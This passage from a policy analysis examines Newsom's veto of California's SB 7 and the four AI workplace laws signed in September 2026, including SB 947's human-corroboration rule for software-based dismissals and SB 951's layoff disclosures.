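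Newsom first objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to "even the most innocuous tools." CalChamber made a similar argument, and the bill's text partly supported it. A program that built weekly schedules could have triggered a notice even if it never harmed anyone. But the bill covered only systems and decisions with a material effect on people, so the most trivial tools would have been exempt.

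Newsom then criticized the limit on customer ratings, which he said could deprive employers of a useful way to reward good workers. He wanted legislation aimed at unfair uses of reviews instead. The limit would have covered bonuses and promotions as well as discipline. However, employers could still have combined ratings with other data, as long as ratings were not the primary input, and managers could have read customer reviews without using an automated system.

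His last reason was that forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency partly covered discipline, termination and deactivation. He wanted to see how well those rules worked before adding new legislation. He had given a similar reason for vetoing the call-center bill, SB 1220, in 2024.

In his veto message, the governor did not object directly to having a person review a dismissal, so a narrower bill that kept human review but dropped most of the notices had a better chance of being signed. CalChamber (2025) welcomed the veto and said that business leaders were ready to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach."

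### What the privacy and civil rights rules covered

Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) noted that Newsom did not explain how much of the problem the privacy rules would address. *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, from Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says the rules cover notice, access to information and opting out of automated decisions, and take effect on January 1, 2026. The rules overlapped with SB 7's provisions on notice and data.

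SB 7 would have imposed duplicate notice requirements on many large companies. It would have excused employers that followed its notice rules from similar requirements in other state laws, but not from the privacy agency's rules, so companies subject to the California Consumer Privacy Act would have had to follow both.

That act applies mainly to for-profit businesses whose revenue or handling of personal data exceeds certain thresholds. The agency's rules therefore leave out government employers (county hospitals, for example), most nonprofits and many small businesses, all of which SB 7 would have covered.

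A right to opt out helps workers who know about it and use it in time, whereas SB 7 would have required human involvement in every dismissal based primarily on software, whether or not the worker asked for it.

California's Civil Rights Department had separate rules on automated decisions, which took effect on October 1, 2025. According to Fisher Phillips, the rules strongly encouraged employers to audit their tools for bias. Such an audit could reveal that a program scored women lower than men for the same work, but it would be less likely to catch a camera that unfairly penalized every driver, regardless of sex or race.

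Newsom was right that the privacy rules were only a partial answer and that nobody yet knew how well they would work. His case for waiting to find out was less persuasive because the rules did not apply to everyone SB 7 covered. Experience with the rules could not show whether county workers or employees of small firms were adequately protected.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 7 had received 28 votes in its final Senate vote but only 45 in the Assembly, where 18 members had not voted. The Senate let the veto stand on March 2, 2026. The federation had vowed to return every year, and its next attempt was a revised bill, SB 947.

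## The revised bills and the laws signed in September 2026

On February 4, 2026, leaders of the national AFL-CIO and of unions from several states met near the capitol in Sacramento to pressure Newsom, who was expected to run for president in 2028. Labor leaders from Nevada and other early primary states said he would need to get tougher on the technology industry if he wanted their support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI* reported Gonzalez's announcement that the federation would sponsor or support two dozen bills that year. The union leaders also cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted protective AI rules even if innovation slowed, which was evidence of public support for regulation in general but not for any of the federation's bills.

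Newsom soon began to speak more urgently about job losses. At an event in Washington on May 19, he said AI would "detonate" the existing order and suggested wage replacement and "universal basic capital," according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026). Two days later he issued the executive order described in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026). It required state agencies to review research on AI and jobs, study severance pay and recommend changes to Cal/WARN, the state law on notice of mass layoffs. The committee's staff noted that the executive order commissioned studies but gave workers no new power. The federation's layoff bill, SB 951, would have gone further by making employers report the jobs they cut because of AI.

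On September 30, the last day he could act on the year's bills, Newsom signed four that the federation had sponsored, including three it co-sponsored with the Teamsters, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

| Law | Main rule | Enforcement | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | A person must corroborate discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, $500 per violation | July 1, 2027 |
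| SB 951 | Employers must give details of AI's role in some mass layoffs | Existing Cal/WARN enforcement | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 1331 | No surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, up to $500 per violation | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 1883 | No AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects neural data | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, up to $500 per violation | January 1, 2027 |

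Only SB 947 sets its own starting date. For the others, the table uses the general starting date for bills signed in 2026, as given by CalChamber (2026).

### What SB 947 requires

SB 947 applies to employers of every size, including state and local governments, but protects only employees. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision.

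The law does not define "solely" or "primarily." On a natural reading, an employer relies solely on software when a low score automatically ends someone's job, or when a manager approves the result without considering anything else. It relies primarily on software when the manager weighs other information but the score matters most. If the score is only a minor reason for the decision, the employer does not have to corroborate it or tell the worker about it.

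As under SB 7, the reviewer can consult sources such as personnel files and witnesses, but SB 947 also allows reliance on the same data the software used. The May version, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026), required an "independent investigation." This change matters most when the data are wrong. If a broken scanner makes a warehouse worker look slow, comparing her score with the scanner's records will not reveal the mistake.

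SB 947 is stricter than SB 7 about when an employer can use the software's output. Under SB 7, a manager who looked for other information and found none could dismiss the worker anyway. SB 947 prohibits the employer from using the output if the reviewer fails to corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The law also makes violations easier to prove. Once someone shows that an employer used software to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. However, the clause that triggers this duty mentions "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions but not terminations, so an employer might argue that it does not apply to dismissals.

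### One dismissal under three sets of rules

Suppose a call center's software flags an employee for dismissal because her calls run too long. Her calls are long because colleagues transfer their most difficult customers to her.

With neither SB 7 nor SB 947 in force, the company could usually dismiss her based on the score alone, because most California employment is at will. A union contract or discrimination law might protect her, and the state's privacy rules might give her some rights if the company were large enough.

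Under SB 7, the company would have had to tell her about the software in advance. Before dismissing her, a manager would have had to review the score and look for other relevant information, which might have revealed the transfers. If the manager missed them, the company could still have dismissed her. She could then have requested a copy of the data from the past year that was used in the decision, and perhaps found the explanation herself.

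Under SB 947, she may first hear about the software when she loses her job. The manager must corroborate the score, but the company might argue that checking the length of her calls against call logs is enough. If the manager notices the transfers and concludes that the score is misleading, the company cannot use it. Otherwise, the company can dismiss her with a written notice that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output. She can request a "meaningful, objective description" of her data, but she has no right to a copy. The law also gives her no right to appeal or sue, so she would have to complain to the Labor Commissioner or persuade a public prosecutor to take her case.

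The company might instead say that the score was a minor factor. It would then send no notice, and she might never learn that software was involved. The employer's burden of proof would help her only if someone found out that the company had used the system. SB 7's advance notice would have made that easier to find out.

SB 7 would have protected independent contractors, including delivery drivers, but SB 947 does not. Some of the sponsors' most vivid examples in 2025 came from Amazon Flex drivers and nurses on staffing apps, whom the new law protects only if they legally count as employees. Uber and Lyft registered opposition to the bill while it still covered contractors.

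### The employers' objections to SB 947

The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce repeated its complaints about the breadth of SB 7 and argued that SB 947 would expose even the smallest employers to costly litigation. It said it understood concerns about dismissals based solely on software, but argued that the bill was "not tailored to those scenarios." It also warned that the bill could discourage development of tools that reduce bias.

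In his statement for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), McNerney replied that the bill did not prohibit automated systems but kept a "human in the loop" for critical employment decisions. This answered the charge that the bill was hostile to technology, but not the complaint about costs.

The coalition also complained that SB 947 undid amendments to SB 7 that employers had won. This was a fair description of the May version, which restored workers' right to sue, the ban on predicting their behavior and the limits on using individual data to set pay. It even included the limit on customer ratings that Newsom had criticized in his veto message.

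By late June, legislators had removed the right to sue and the limits on pay data and customer ratings. Later amendments removed the ban on behavioral prediction and replaced the independent investigation with corroboration. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators replaced "worker" with "employee" and reduced the right to a copy of one's data to a right to a description of it.

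The Assembly passed the final version 53 to 14, compared with 45 to 17 for SB 7, and the Senate agreed 28 to 10. Gonzalez said in Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), "It should be a stronger bill," but she defended the bill's central idea that no algorithm should fire or discipline people without human oversight.

### SB 951, from advance notice to disclosure

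SB 951, by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, changed even more. The spring version would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before AI or other automation displaced workers, and barred them from discharging those workers in the meantime (California Senate, *SB 951*, 2026). The rule would have applied to cuts affecting 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less, according to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers. Employers would also have had to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of the technology.

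Cal/WARN already required 60 days' notice when an establishment with at least 75 workers laid off 50 or more within 30 days. According to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 951* (2026), amendments in May cut the bill's notice period to 60 days. Amendments in June raised its threshold to 50 workers. The June version still covered contractors and public agencies, and it gave displaced workers at larger employers the first chance to bid for other positions there.

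Public employers objected that this right would conflict with civil service rules and union contracts on seniority and rehiring. The Assembly privacy committee then proposed moving the layoff rules into Cal/WARN, partly because an employer could otherwise have owed different notices to workers in the same layoff. The duty to report hiring freezes remained in the bill longer, and was still there on August 20, according to *Bill of the Week* (2026) from RCRC, an association of rural counties that opposed the bill's coverage of public agencies.

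According to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the final law adds information to notices that Cal/WARN already required. If AI or other automation replaced jobs and caused a mass layoff, relocation or plant closure "in whole or in substantial part," the notice must say so at the top. It must also give the number, occupations and locations of the affected jobs, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of technology. The state's Employment Development Department must publish summaries of the notices and a quarterly statewide total.

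SB 951 gives workers no extra time and no special claim to other jobs at the company. It also creates no separate penalty for leaving out the information about AI. A company that lays off 40 people, or stops hiring and shrinks as people leave, can avoid the disclosure.

In place of the hiring notices, the department must report to the legislature by January 1, 2028 on how AI affects hiring. The law lists four possible components but requires only one. The most ambitious is a set of recommendations for a future hiring-notice law, and the easiest is a summary of existing research.

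### The evidence on job displacement

The federation argued that the state needed reliable data before it could respond well to job losses. The federation and its allies called AI "an existential threat to human workers, government revenue, and society" in their letter supporting SB 951. Gonzalez had used similar language in October 2025, but the threat described in the letter was economic. They wrote that companies had cited AI as the cause of nearly 72,000 job cuts since 2023, including about 55,000 in 2025.

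Those figures came from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that tracks announced layoffs and the reasons employers give. Its 2025 count was 54,836, which is small in a country with more than 150 million jobs. The count also depends on employers' explanations, and they may have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, 59% said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders."

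In official notices, employers may have the opposite incentive. New York began asking about AI in its layoff notices in 2025. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed SB 951, said that employers had since filed more than 160 mass termination notices and attributed none solely to AI. The group concluded that a bill covering only layoffs "caused in whole" by AI depended on a fact that was almost impossible to establish. The committee's staff agreed, and Reyes accepted the broader "substantial part" wording.

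The New York figures do not rule out a role for AI in those layoffs. A company that replaced half a department's work with software during a sales slump could truthfully say that AI was not the only cause. California's wording is more likely to cover such a case, but the employer still has to judge what counts as "substantial", which the law does not define.

The examples in the committee's analysis show why the wording matters. When Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, cut about 40% of its staff, he said that AI tools allowed smaller teams to do the work. A large enough layoff of that kind in California would probably require disclosure. Oracle laid off 30,000 people worldwide to help pay for AI infrastructure, but SB 951 covers only layoffs in which technology replaces or automates positions.

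State researchers are also using data that do not depend on employers' explanations. In June, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) announced an AI-Unemployment Tracker, which the California Policy Lab at UCLA developed with the Employment Development Department. Newsom's order had called for a dashboard based on unemployment insurance data. Such data can show rising claims in industries that use AI heavily, but not why a particular person lost a job. They also miss many young people who never find a first job, because unemployment insurance generally requires past earnings.

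None of this evidence establishes how many Californians have lost work to AI. It supports the federation's narrower argument for SB 951, collecting better data, more strongly than it supports a forecast of mass unemployment.

### The two surveillance laws

AB 1331, which stalled in 2025, also became law in a narrower form. The version described in the California Legislature's September 2025 analysis covered bathrooms, locker rooms, changing areas and lactation spaces. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), covers only bathrooms. Employers may not monitor employees there without a court order, and employees can usually leave tracking devices outside.

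The exceptions are fairly broad. Employers may log when someone enters and leaves, and may require a badge or personal alarm that does not record audio or video and has no built-in AI. Employees whom the law requires to stay available during breaks do not have the right to leave a device behind. California already prohibited employers from recording audio or video in restrooms, so AB 1331 mainly adds protection from other tools, such as location trackers. The federation described it as a ban on AI surveillance, but it also covers tools without AI.

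AB 1883 revives part of AB 1221, the other surveillance bill that failed in 2025. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use AI surveillance tools to recognize or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect data by measuring their nervous system activity. An earlier version also limited facial recognition and barred employers from inferring traits such as religion or disability.

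Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, that her hoarse voice had made her struggle with a system that scored her empathy. AB 1883 might prohibit that system, but an employer could argue that it rates how she speaks rather than what she feels. Under another clause, the law does not prohibit using surveillance tools "to ensure safety." A trucking company might rely on that clause to keep a camera that monitors drivers for anger or distress, but the text is unclear on whether it could.

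### Seven wins out of nine

Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that CalMatters counted on the unions' priority list. The list belonged to a coalition that included the federation, the Communications Workers of America, SAG-AFTRA, the Teamsters and the California Nurses Association. An earlier version of the CalMatters article, published before all the decisions were known, said that labor got "only some" of what it wanted.

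Newsom vetoed the two bills that would have protected health care workers. The earlier article identified them as SB 903, which would have prohibited replacing mental health workers with AI, and AB 2575, which would have protected health care workers from retaliation for refusing to follow an AI recommendation. He signed AB 1979, another health care bill on the list, which keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions. A nurse who overrules the software may still lack the specific protection from retaliation that AB 2575 would have provided.

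The count makes the year look somewhat better for unions than it was. It leaves out bills that never reached Newsom and treats a heavily amended bill as a full win. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports a third veto, which the count also appears to exclude. The vetoed bill would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their members' work.

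Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that the new laws were a "breakthrough moment" in a field with "literally no rules of the road." The second remark was an exaggeration, since California already had privacy and civil rights rules on automated decisions. SB 947 added a requirement that every employer have a person corroborate a dismissal based primarily on software.

It is hard to say how much the unions' presidential threat influenced Newsom. He might have signed SB 947 anyway, because it no longer contained two of the three things he had objected to in SB 7, the advance notices and the limit on customer ratings. Other laws he signed that month are harder to explain this way. SB 928 prohibits California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, and AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people, although in 2024 he had vetoed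 bills that reserved trucking and call-center work for people. The AFL-CIO told Johnson that it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

### Putting the laws into practice

As of early December 2026, none of the four laws had taken effect, so workers could not yet file complaints under them. In September, CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) warned employers that SB 947's duties would apply in addition to existing regulations. For many large companies, those regulations include the privacy agency's rules.

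The effect of SB 947 will depend heavily on the Labor Commissioner. The May version required the commissioner to enforce it, but the final law only allows the commissioner to do so. Legislative staff expected the broader May version to cost the state's labor department at least millions of dollars a year. If the commissioner's office lacks money or staff, employees without a right to sue may wait a long time for an investigation.

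SB 947 keeps SB 7's waiver for union contracts, so unions can bargain for advance notice, appeals or the other rights the legislature removed.
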